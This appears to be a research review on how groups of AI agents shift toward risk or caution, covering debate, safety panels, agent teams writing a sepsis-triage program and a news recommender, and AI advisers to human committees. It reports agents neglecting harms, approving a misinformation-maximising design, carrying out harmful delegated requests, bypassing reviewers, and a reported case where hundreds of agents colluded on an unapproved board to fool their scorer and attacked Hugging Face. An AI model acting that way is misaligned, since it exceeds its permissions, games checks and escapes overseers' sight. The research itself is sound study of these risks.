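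Using different models helps a group only if they start with different answers. Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, compared groups of three copies of one model with groups that mixed models, mainly on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Mixed groups outperformed their average member by more, but fell further short of their best member. Both effects disappeared once the researchers accounted for the number of different answers members started with.

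Researchers who want copies of a model to disagree usually give them personas, short descriptions in the prompt of the kind of person to act as. This works, but it means the researcher has chosen which way the group leans.

### Pairs that never spoke

The most closely matched experiments on people's and AI agents' appetite for risk use the Caltech foraging game, in which higher-numbered locations are riskier. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* tested copies of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on this game. Among 100 agents playing alone without personas, the standard deviation of their choices was only 0.70 locations, about half that of people. The researchers therefore gave another 800 agents risk-averse, neutral or risky personas and put them in 400 pairs.

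Like people, the agents moved toward their partners. Among people, the bolder partner moved farther (0.54 locations, versus 0.34 for the cautious partner), but among the agents with personas, the cautious partner moved farther (0.67, versus 0.36 for the bolder partner).

On average, the agents with personas chose location 5.48 alone and 5.63 in pairs. Those without personas went from 4.26 to 4.01, and people from 4.94 to 4.85. (These are the players' own choices, so the rounding of halfway points does not affect them.) One could read polarization into these figures, because the boldest population became bolder and the most cautious one became more cautious. The changes are small, though, and the researchers did not test them as polarization. The different kinds of pair also point the other way:

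| Personas in the pair | Average choice alone | Average choice in the pair | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky and risky | 7.18 | 6.93 | −0.25 |
| Risky and neutral | 5.82 | 5.76 | −0.06 |
| Risky and averse | 5.15 | 5.67 | +0.52 |
| Averse and neutral | 3.78 | 4.14 | +0.36 |

The solo figures are approximate, because they combine the averages for everyone with a given persona, not just the members of those pairs. Still, polarization should have made the risky pairs riskier and the averse–neutral pairs more cautious, and the opposite happened. The overall rise of 0.15 comes entirely from pairs with a risk-averse member. Perhaps the risk-averse agents gave in to their partners, or perhaps the halfway rule took them to locations they had rarely tried alone, where they found the rewards worth the danger.

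The agents also responded less than people did to their partner's position and to the result of the previous round. A person who was one location further out than their partner tended to move back by 0.37 locations in the next round, but an agent moved back by only 0.08. After a capture, people retreated by about 0.36 locations compared with a successful round, and agents by 0.04. When asked to divide the credit or blame, the agents split it evenly in 74% of rounds, and how they split it barely predicted how much they compromised. There is little sign here that agents took more risk because someone else would share the blame.

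None of this tests what discussion does, because the partners could not talk.

### Discussions that end near the middle

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* describes a simulation based on Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment with French students. Four agents discuss a question until they agree. Their opinions start at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, so the average is 1.5. If the agents polarize as the students did, that average should rise.

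Discussion did not polarize the simulated groups on average. The mean shift across 24 configurations was −0.09, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.33 to +0.15 based on the variation between configurations. The interval is rough because only three models produced all 24 results, but it excludes the 0.28 rise in the students' opinion of de Gaulle, measured on the same scale. In 21 of the 24 runs, the agents compromised on a final average between 1 and 2. The simulation is decent evidence against polarization as strong as the students', though it can't rule out a weaker effect.

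The researchers also tried adding one of five sentences to every agent's description. Telling agents to express their real views instead of settling in the middle made the discussions two and a half times as long, but opinions ended up in about the same place. More discussion therefore evidently does not have to make opinions more extreme. The only sentence with a clear effect on the final average told agents that they would rather not hold up the group, and it lowered the average by 0.23 points.

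However, polarization has little chance to appear in this set-up. With one agent each at 0, 1, 2 and 3, there is no majority to join, and 1.5 is an obvious compromise. Agents that were assigned their ratings also may not have had different reasons for them, and the persuasive-arguments theory predicts little change when agents have no new reasons to share. Starting opinions of 2, 2, 2 and −1 would be a better test, since the majority would be well above the average.

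Whether discussion brings agents close to consensus can depend on the model, even between successive models from the same company. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which ten agents discussed subsidies for electric cars over 20 rounds, repeated with six models. On a scale from −1 to +1, the agents' opinions had a standard deviation of 0.47 at the start. By the end it had fallen to 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.12 with GPT-5.6 Sol, but only to 0.34 with GPT-4.1 and 0.36 with Claude Sonnet 5.

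The researchers also asked agents the same questions every round without letting them hear from each other. Claude Opus 5 agents still converged, to a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.16 when they held discussions. GPT-4.1 agents drifted apart, to a standard deviation of 0.60. These results differ from the studies of people in which repeating a question without discussion changed nothing. An experimenter who compares AI agents' opinions before and after a meeting could therefore wrongly credit the meeting with a change that would have happened without it.

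Discussion did make a difference when the researchers gave agents firmer personas that were committed to one side. Without discussion, every agent in the five models they tested stayed on its side, but with discussion, only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents did. No group that started neutral split into opposing camps. These are opinions about economic policy, however, and an agent that changes its position on subsidies might not do so on whether a release could hurt someone.

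### More willing to harm one person

AI agents shift most clearly in one direction when they discuss moral dilemmas. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* tested six models on such dilemmas, first alone and then in pairs or threes of the same model that talked for six rounds. Agents rated how acceptable an action was from 1 to 7, where a higher rating meant accepting harm to someone for a greater benefit.

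Discussion raised the ratings when the action meant harming a person directly, such as pushing one person to save five. The odds that an agent would rate the action above any given level were about 1.8 times as high in groups as alone. Groups of two and three did not differ significantly. Across all the dilemmas, Google's Gemma 3 showed the largest effect, with odds about five times as high, while GPT-4.1's ratings shifted only in groups of three.

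Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because discussion makes people more sensitive to consequences. Some models instead gave less weight to moral rules, and others became more impartial between strangers and people close to them.

This is a change in what agents will accept, which is closer to appetite for risk than to an error of judgement. But the dilemmas state what will happen, so the agents don't have to weigh a chance of harm. A release committee whose members shifted in the same way might treat a harm of 1,000 as though it were 500 and approve releases that each member would have rejected alone.

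There is reason to doubt that this would happen, though, because the shift did not appear in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save many. Approving a software release seems more like flipping a switch than pushing somebody. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of talking to others from that of having six more rounds to think. Before attributing the shift to discussion, one would want to see a single agent consider the dilemma six times, given what Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found about agents that were merely asked again.

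### Peers who call something unsafe

Pressure from others has made agents more cautious on panels that check content for safety. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, judge whether texts were safe. The models judged each text alone, then again after reading a message with verdicts from six made-up peers. In a comparison condition, the six peers abstained.

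When the peers contradicted them, reviewers who would have said "safe" switched to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time, but those who would have said "unsafe" switched to "safe" only 16.8% of the time. For example, all six models correctly judged a question about how to gut a fish to be safe, but all six changed their answer after the peers called it unsafe.

A majority vote made this worse. A panel of all six models, which needed four votes to flag an item, flagged 43% of the harmless items when the peers were silent and 100% when the peers wrongly called the items unsafe. In the second case, the average reviewer flagged only 87.5%. If six reviewers each flagged items at that rate independently, at least four would agree to flag a harmless item about 97% of the time. The panel's rate was higher, apparently because most reviewers flagged nearly everything, while one, Qwen2.5-32B, changed its answers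 little and lowered the average.

When the peers wrongly called harmful items safe, the panel missed 7.7% of them, compared with 6.3% when the peers were silent. False rejections rose sharply, while false approvals hardly changed. This counts as a cautious shift, but it happened because the panel stopped distinguishing harmless text from harmful text, not because it weighed the costs and decided to be careful. If a release panel behaved this way, one mistaken alarm that everyone reads before voting could block sound releases that the members had judged correctly on their own.

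Real panels may not be this easily swayed. The peers' messages were scripted and gave no reasons, the models were small, and the commercial models that Hu and Qu tried varied widely. Part of the effect also did not come from persuasion. The average reviewer flagged 36.4% of harmless items when alone and 56.5% when asked again with six silent peers in the prompt.

### Agreement that adds little evidence

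A group can also become less reliable without leaning further toward risk or caution. Three members who reach the same conclusion separately provide more evidence than three who copied it from one another. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured how much of that evidence remains after a debate. They had three copies of a small open model answer questions, read one another's responses and answer again. In a comparison condition, each agent had the same number of rounds to reconsider but never saw the others' answers.

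By the twelfth round, 94% to 99% of the debating groups that had started out divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups that reconsidered alone. To measure how independent the agents still were, the researchers calculated an effective number of voters,

*n* = 3/(1 + 2*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the error correlation, the degree to which the members are right and wrong on the same questions. If their errors are unrelated, *ρ* is 0 and three agents count as three voters. If they are always right or wrong together, *ρ* is 1 and they count as one. After twelve rounds of debate, the three agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, which means a correlation of at least 0.9. Agents that reconsidered alone still counted as 1.70 to 2.10.

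This loss of independence came with very little gain in accuracy. In shorter debates of three rounds, the groups did about one percentage point better than a simple majority of the first answers. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often than when they reconsidered alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats unanimity as a sign that a release is safe.

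The agents often changed their answers before working out any argument of their own. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the others' messages. With the model Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the agents that would go on to change their answer had already changed it by then, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered alone. The reasoning that such an agent writes next may only justify a choice it has already made, but its peers then read that reasoning as a new argument.

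Even so, on the same model, messages containing only a peer's reasoning moved an agent about twice as far as messages containing only the peer's final answer. This resembles Isenberg's conclusion that arguments affect people more than social comparison does. However, the reasoning-only messages don't fully isolate the effect of arguments, because an agent can usually tell from the reasoning which answer the peer preferred.

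When the first answers split two to one and the group later became unanimous, it ended with the majority's original answer 73% to 83% of the time. Majorities that win this often may polarize a group only slightly. Suppose three agents each favour a risky option with probability 0.6. If a majority of two always won, the group would choose the risky option 64.8% of the time. If a majority of two won two-thirds of the time, the group would choose it 60% of the time, the same as a single agent. At the observed rates of 73% to 83%, it would do so about 61% to 62% of the time. The example is only illustrative, since Batra and colleagues' questions often had more than two options and were mostly not about risk. But it shows how debate could remove nearly all of the agents' independence while barely changing how much risk the group takes on average.

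Human groups lose good ideas too. Tak and colleagues compared their AI groups with 500 group chats between people. The AI groups followed majorities more often, settled sooner and were less likely to bring up an answer that only one member had started with. But results varied widely between models. Among people who began with the right answer, 19.6% ended with a wrong one. The figure was 78.7% for groups of three copies of the small model Qwen3-4B and 12.2% for copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

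A news report by Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes research in *Science Advances* that also found agents reaching consensus by adopting the popular view. Quick agreement alone does not show groupthink, because an agent that has adopted its peers' answer may have no doubts left to hide. *GILCID* proposes a way to measure groupthink among AI agents, based on the classical theory and experiments with people. A convincing measure has to find cases where an agent gives one answer privately and supports another publicly.

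### What changes when the group grows

Most of these groups had two to six members, and larger ones can behave differently. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which agents repeatedly meet in pairs and each picks one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. To simulate very large groups, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to pick each word after every possible history, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities.

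One experiment tested four models on eleven pairs of words. Groups often settled more strongly on a word that individual agents already favoured, as one would expect from polarization. But some groups developed a strong preference when the individual agents had none, and others settled on the word their members had initially disfavoured. For one pair, single Llama agents preferred one word while groups of six or more settled on the other, a reversal that a test with three agents would have missed.

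A reversal like that can happen because an agent's preference changes with what it has just seen. An agent may slightly prefer one word at the start but pick the other after seeing a mixed history. Majority arithmetic can't produce such a reversal, because it only exaggerates an existing lean. To predict what a group will do, we need to know both each member's private first answer and how members react to one another's answers.

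Group size also affects how predictable the result is. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can decide which word the agents agree on. In a large group, the effects of chance average out, and above a certain size the agents agree on the same word every time they reach a consensus. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

These figures do not apply directly to safety decisions. The game rewards agents for agreeing, and neither word is better than the other, whereas a release committee is supposed to get the answer right. The findings are more relevant if the committee's members are instructed to reach a consensus, because agreement then becomes a goal in itself.

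### Why the experiments disagree

The results differ partly because the tasks reward different things. The foraging game rewards risks that work out, so a cautious agent can gain by following a bolder one. The word game rewards only agreement. The dilemmas and the safety reviews offer no reward, which leaves more room for habits from training. Safety training can't fully explain the results, however. It could explain why reviewers give in so easily to a peer who calls something unsafe, but it would also lead us to expect groups to resist direct harm in the moral dilemmas, and they became more accepting of it.

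The choice of model seems at least as important, since models given identical instructions ended up anywhere from near-consensus to lasting division. This makes it risky to generalise from the foraging results, which come from one model, or from the safety panels and the debates, which mostly used small models. The experiment on car subsidies included recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and both converged strongly, which suggests that newer models don't necessarily hold on to their opinions better than older ones.

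Personas can also create the lean that the experiment is supposed to measure. Half of the 800 foraging agents received a risky persona. If the researchers had made half of them risk-averse instead, the starting average would have been lower, and the population might have shifted differently. A real panel of copies with no personas would probably start closer together than any of these groups.

Some of the experiments also did not involve discussion. The foragers could not speak, the peers on the safety panels were lines of text that could not reply, and the poker players were competing. Only some of the experiments in which agents did talk tested what the same agents would have done with more time alone.

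None of these experiments asked for the lowest acceptable odds before and after a discussion, as Stoner did with people. A company could test fairly cheaply whether discussion makes its own panel take more risk. It could give the agents proposed releases with stated chances of harm and stakes, and record three answers to each: the agents' first votes alone, their votes after several more rounds alone, and their votes after the same number of rounds together. The difference between the first two would be the effect of reconsidering, and the difference between the last two the effect of the group. Because the chances and stakes are known, the company could also see whether a shift toward risk or caution had brought the panel closer to the right decisions.

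## Do teams of AI agents that divide the work let more harm through than one agent?

Teams of agents that divide the work often let more harm through than one agent, at least when the agents are copies of Anthropic's Claude models. In two recent studies, teams wrote software that missed more sick patients and recommended more false news than software written by one agent. The difference ranged from almost nothing to 59 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. This may be because no agent checks the finished product, or because one notices a fault and leaves it to the others. Majority voting can't explain the difference, because the agents in such a team don't vote on how much risk to accept.

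### Leaving it to somebody else

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports the best-known experiment on diffusion of responsibility. New York University students sat in separate rooms and discussed their personal problems over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and one of them seemed to be having a seizure. Only one microphone worked at a time, so participants could not find out what any other listeners were doing. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were. This comparison included only 52 people.

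Darley and Latané suggest that people who share a duty may fail to act because they feel it less strongly, expect less of the blame, or assume that somebody else has already called for help. The people who did nothing were still concerned. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right.

Even if each person is less likely to act, a group may still do as well as one person, because it has more people who might act. If each of *n* listeners independently goes for help with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is

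1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

From the percentages above, the victim's chance of getting help by the end of the seizure was about the same with one listener (85%), two (86%) and five (84%). But help came later when there were more listeners. By the same method, Darley and Latané estimate that after 45 seconds the victim's chance of having been helped was about 50% with one listener and zero with five.

A team therefore does worse than one agent only if sharing responsibility makes each agent much less likely to act. Suppose a single agent tests its finished program 90% of the time. If eight agents decided independently and each tested the program only 25% of the time, at least one of them would still test it about 90% of the time.

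People may also behave worse when they doubt that their choice is *pivotal*, meaning that it changes the outcome. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), the economists Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech offered people money to agree to the killing of mice. Some people decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight about eight mice, all of which died if even one member took the money. People in groups were more likely to take it. If each of the other seven members takes the money with probability one half, refusing it has only a 1 in 128 chance of saving the mice, so a member can easily conclude that they will die anyway.

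Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, give "diffusion of responsibility" a more formal meaning. They call an agent responsible for an outcome if at some point it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffuse if two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome. For example, if the US president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure because either could have made it law. Naumov and Tao prove that when agents act in turn and can see every earlier move, they can rule out diffusion only through an "elected dictatorship", in which their moves always end up giving one agent the whole choice. With only two agents, one must be a dictator from the start.

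This formal notion is about who could have prevented an outcome, while the behavioural one is about whether people act differently in company. The two do not always coincide. No member of a group of eight could save the mice alone, so by Naumov and Tao's definition nobody in the group was responsible for their deaths, yet people behaved worse in the groups than alone. Researchers who study AI teams measure the behavioural kind by comparing how often agents act against a harm when working alone and with colleagues.

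### A program that decides whom to treat

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a team of agents, made up of a manager and eight coders, with a single agent. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents could learn from 400 synthetic patient records that stated who had sepsis. The researchers tested the program on 100 more patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

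No program can both catch 95% of the 28 sepsis cases and stay within the budget. To catch that many, it would have to treat at least 27 patients, and the average cost would be $1,445 even if it treated no healthy patients by mistake. A program that stays within the budget can treat at most 14 patients, so it must miss at least half of the cases. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to reduce the cost. Their safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

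Teams of copies of Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, scored 59 percentage points lower on safety than a single copy, missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis cases. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

On the other software task, the gap did not grow as models became more capable, although these figures seem to show that pattern. The agents wrote a program that picked 50 of 90 news articles to recommend. Half of the 90 were misinformation, and the false ones tended to attract more readers. The agents had to keep misinformation to 5% of the list while getting 5 million views. Picking the 50 most popular articles would have brought only 4.3 million views, and 72% of those articles would have been false. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap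 on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An operator who tests a team on one task therefore can't assume that it will be equally safe on another.

A lower safety score doesn't necessarily mean worse software. A program that treated all 100 patients would get a perfect safety score but spend four times the budget, and the teams that missed more cases generally spent less. The teams may have known how many patients their program would miss and accepted that number, which would mean they were more willing to take risks than a single agent. Or they may have skipped a check by never running the finished program. The final scores fit both explanations, so Srinivasan and colleagues looked at the agents' working records.

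### Testing, noticing and fixing

According to the model that labelled these records, teams of Mythos Preview agents were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it missed sepsis cases, and to try to fix it. The researchers then used *mediation analysis*, a statistical method that estimates how much of a difference in results is explained by an intermediate step.

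They began with the average gap across the five models, 24.1 points in favour of the single agent. Next they compared single agents and teams that were alike in whether anyone had tested the program, and the gap fell to 18.4 points. Accounting also for whether anyone had noticed the harm reduced it to 16.8, and accounting for whether anyone had tried to fix it reduced it to 3.9, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Together, the three behaviours account for

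(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 = 84%

of the gap. The order of the steps affects how much each seems to explain. Still, the drop at the last step is by far the largest, as one would expect if testing helps mainly when somebody acts on the result.

This does not mean that diffusion of responsibility caused 84% of the gap. The researchers randomly assigned runs to a team or a single agent, but not whether agents tested or fixed the program. An agent that gives more weight to patients' safety might be more likely both to attempt a fix and to write a more cautious program in the first place. Fixing is also very close to the result it is supposed to explain, because it consists of changing the program to catch more cases. Finally, the model that labelled the records had access to each run's outcome, which could still have influenced the behaviours it reported even though it had to quote evidence for each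 one.

The same analysis explains little of the gap for the news recommender. Accounting for the three behaviours reduced the average gap only from 12.4 points to 10.4, a 16% reduction that was not statistically significant. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the behaviours' effect really is small, because their estimate of it is fairly precise. An agent noticed the harm in only about 7% of the plain team runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. No agent in the Mythos Preview teams noticed it, although that model had the smallest gap.

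Another possible explanation is that a team can end up with a less safe design because each member considers only its own part, even if every member tests its work. Earlier results from Shen and colleagues, who gave agents a similar recommender task, suggest this. The single agent combined a language model's predictions with fixed rules, such as a filter for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 runs, while the team relied on the model's predictions alone in 37 of 50.

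### What helped and what didn't

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, whichever agent did the reviewing, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told the reviewers to test whether the whole system was still safe.

One reason may be that reviewers, in the records Shen and colleagues examined, tended to run the existing tests and approve the work if it passed. In one run, an agent came up with a way of ranking news that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method, but approved the first agent's without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues also suspect that having a reviewer may make agents check their own work less closely.

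On the sepsis task, the gap did not close either when every coder was told that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem in any module. Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager also failed to close it.

The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification. The safety lead was a coder whom the manager made responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. Before dividing up the work, the manager wrote the specification, which set out what the whole system had to achieve, and every coder received a copy. The table shows each arrangement's gain over the plain team in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points.

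| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety lead | Safety specification | Lead and specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | −0.6 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 19.1 |

The combination did better than a plain single agent on every model except Opus 4.7. With Mythos Preview, it caught about 25 percentage points more of the cases than the single agent. Whether that is an improvement depends on the cost of the extra treatment and how much the hospital should be willing to pay, which the safety score doesn't measure.

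The safety lead and the specification seem to work in different ways. Teams with a safety lead were more likely to test the program and fix it. The specification had little effect on testing or fixing, and the researchers infer that it made coders more cautious when making decisions within their own modules.

On the news recommender, the safety lead and the specification together recovered 8.5 of the 12.4 points on average. The lead alone gained 1.5 points, which could easily be chance, while the specification alone gained 5.3. The case for appointing a safety lead therefore depends mostly on the sepsis task.

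Tests on a different kind of work, writing business proposals, offer some support. Giving an ethics lead authority over the rest of the team raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1 teams above those of a single agent. But only finished proposals received a score, so the comparison left out agents that refused unethical requests. In one group, it left out 124 of 150 single-agent runs, perhaps many of them because the agent had been appropriately cautious.

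All of these agents were Claude models. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and its fellowship programme supported the work. The company has an interest in how its models appear, although the finding that its most capable model missed far more sepsis cases in a team is unfavourable to it. The researchers have published their code, so others can repeat the experiments with different models.

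### Earlier evidence from teams and delegation

Shen and colleagues had already found such gaps with Opus 4.1. They based ten consulting tasks on cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies, such as a bank that increased its profits through discriminatory lending. Teams' proposals scored higher than single agents' as business plans but 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents' more frequent refusals explained part of the difference, but without refusals the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated some of the proposals also judged the teams' work less ethical.

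Some agents in those teams emailed objections to their colleagues, who ignored the objections and then left the objectors off further emails. Diffusion of responsibility can't explain the objectors' part in what happened, because they did not leave the problem to others.

When Shen and colleagues switched to Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared on the consulting and sepsis tasks but remained on the recommender task. Srinivasan and colleagues later found large sepsis gaps with the newer Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which suggests that better training was not solving the problem. A team's setup may matter as much as the model, since the sepsis gap with Opus 4.1 was about 15 points in the earlier study and 5 in the later one. The later study is not an independent confirmation, because all four of its authors worked on the earlier one.

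Shen and colleagues found no similar gap with OpenAI's models, but those results are weak evidence. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, so a team could not score much lower. GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models 49 plainly harmful requests. Each model received the requests first alone, then as a "principal" that could delegate them to a "subordinate" copy of itself, which saw only the principal's instructions. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully carried out 30.6% of the requests when alone, while with delegation the subordinate fully carried out its instructions in 77.6% of cases. For Qwen3-Max, the figure rose from 14.3% to 63.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 20.4% to 4.1% because the principal refused more requests or passed on only harmless parts.

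This comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers put the principals under extra pressure, such as a deadline, but not the agents working alone, so the pressure may have caused some of the increases. They also counted an instruction as fully carried out even if the principal had removed the harmful part before passing it on. GPT-5 passed on the harmful intent in only 2% of cases, yet its subordinate fully carried out its instructions in 37%. Ying and colleagues take this as a sign that the principals had not removed enough, but some of those instructions may have been harmless. The result for DeepSeek is harder to dismiss, because it passed on the harmful intent in 65% of cases.

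Making the principal more accountable seems to affect models differently. A measure that Ying and colleagues call accountability tracing cut DeepSeek's harmful delegation from 65.3% to 6.1%, but with GPT-5 the share of instructions carried out in full rose from 36.7% to 53.1%.

### Were the agents just following instructions?

Srinivasan and colleagues also consider a more charitable explanation for their results. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and a coder that rewrites a colleague's module without being asked can do damage. Perhaps the coders did exactly what the manager asked, and the manager never assigned anyone to make the whole system safe.

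That is probably not the whole explanation, because telling every coder to fix any safety problem anywhere did not close the gap on the sepsis task, and reviewers who were told to check the whole system did not catch more problems. These results fit diffusion of responsibility better, since everybody had the duty and could leave it to somebody else. They are not conclusive, though, because the coders worked at the same time. One that finished early might have had no complete system to test, whereas a safety lead could wait for the others to finish.

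Some of the gap may also arise because agents aren't told about a goal, rather than because they leave it to others. Shen and colleagues found that a constraint tended to disappear when the manager left it out of the instructions for a sub-task. A safety specification restores the constraint, and on the sepsis task the specification alone recovered 15 of the 24 points without any increase in testing.

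An experiment could separate these explanations by giving a single agent one module to write, with the other seven already finished. The experimenters would tell some agents that they were working alone, and others that seven colleagues were working on the same system. If both groups neglected the safety of the whole system equally often, the cause would be the narrow task. If only the agents told about colleagues neglected it, the cause would be diffusion of responsibility.

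Agents do not always keep to their assigned tasks, either. In experiments in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), agents with separate tasks often bypassed an unavailable reviewer to make changes for one another, although nobody had told them to help.

A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the research nonprofit METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible problems, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored their answers. The attack seems to have been mainly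 an attempt to learn how that program worked. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the records. One of the models they used had taken part in the attack (Mother Jones, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026).

Following instructions can't explain this, because agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI's report, as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". The incident doesn't look much like the seizure experiment either, where bystanders failed to act, because these agents worked together and achieved things that none of them could have achieved alone. We also can't tell from this incident how much the group changed each agent's behaviour,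 because nobody has reported what the same agents would have done with the same impossible problems if they had never found one another.

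## How do people decide about risk when AI sits in the group?

AI can influence a decision about risk without making it. A manager may ask a chatbot whether a release looks safe, or a review board may read a model's risk score before it votes. In experiments, such advice often changes what people decide, especially when several AI advisers agree or when the advice comes with reasons. It is much less clear whether the advice makes people take more risk, because most experiments measured accuracy, conformity, generosity or honesty instead.

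The effect also depends on what seat the AI holds. An adviser to one person makes a recommendation that the person can ignore. An adviser to a group gives the same recommendation to every member. A voting member has a say that counts toward the result even if everyone else disagrees, and a delegate acts on somebody's behalf, so that person may never see the individual decisions. (AI can also chair a discussion or argue against the favoured plan, but those roles are a matter of how the meeting is run.)

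### A second opinion or a shared mistake

Adding an AI to a group could improve its decisions about risk or make them worse. If the AI makes different mistakes from the people and has no stake in the launch, it should add an independent view that moderates a reckless group. But the members may all copy the same mistake from the AI, and someone who can blame it afterwards may accept a risk that she would otherwise refuse.

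A small calculation shows how the same AI could have either effect on errors. Suppose three people decide on releases by majority vote, and each independently approves a bad release 30% of the time. The committee then approves 21.6% of bad releases. Replacing one person with an equally accurate and independent AI would not change this figure.

Now suppose the AI advises all three people instead. They see its verdict before voting, and each copies it half the time and otherwise judges alone. When the AI is wrong about a bad release, each member errs with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, so the committee errs 71.8% of the time. When the AI is right, each member errs with probability 0.15 and the committee errs 6.1% of the time. If the AI is wrong with probability *e*, the committee approves a bad release with probability

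0.718*e* + 0.061(1 − *e*).

With *e* at 30%, the committee's false approval rate is 25.8%, so the advice makes the committee worse even though the AI is as good a judge as any member. The advice helps only if the AI is wrong less than about 24% of the time. At 20%, the false approval rate falls to 19.2%, but it would fall further, to 17.4%, if the AI took one of the three seats and voted before anyone saw its verdict.

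This depends on the members copying the AI whether or not it is right. Members who could spot its mistakes would do much better. In practice, people find this hard and tend to accept some bad advice and reject some good advice.

### A robot that encouraged risk

The most direct evidence on risk-taking comes from an experiment with one person and one robot. In *The Robot Made Me Do It* (2021), Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues had 180 psychology students play a computer game with 30 balloons. Each key press inflated the balloon and earned a penny. Players could collect the money and move on at any time, but they lost the money from any balloon that burst. Some played alone, some beside a humanoid robot that only gave the instructions, and some beside the same robot programmed to urge them to keep pumping. If a player in this last group stopped before 50 pumps, the robot might ask, "Why did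 you stop pumping?"

The students whom the robot encouraged had a median number of pumps 1.23 times that of students who played alone, and they burst 1.38 times as many balloons. The silent robot made almost no difference to either number.

They also earned about 20% more than the students who played alone, which makes sense given how the game works. A balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from the 1st to the 128th, so a player who planned to make *n* pumps would earn

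*n*(128 − *n*)/128

pence on average. This is highest at 64 pumps, where it comes to 32 pence. Someone who stops at 35 earns about 25 pence. By encouraging people who stopped before 50, the robot was mostly pushing them toward the best strategy. This was a shift toward risk that improved the results, and the experiment does not show whether people would have followed the robot past the point where more pumping lost them money.

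Students who played alone pumped less after a balloon burst, but those with the encouraging robot did not. An adviser that keeps people from learning from failure could be dangerous when more than a few pence is at stake. However, students with the silent robot did not reliably cut back either, so the encouragement may not be the whole explanation.

The robot followed a script, and no person encouraged any of the players, so we can't tell whether a human would have been more or less persuasive. The players also decided alone. In a committee, other members might have objected to the robot's advice or repeated it.

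### Moral choices and real donations

Advice from AI can also change moral choices, at least when it comes with reasons. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), 165 people answered 18 dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered without influence. The others first heard answers that went against the usual view on 12 of the dilemmas.

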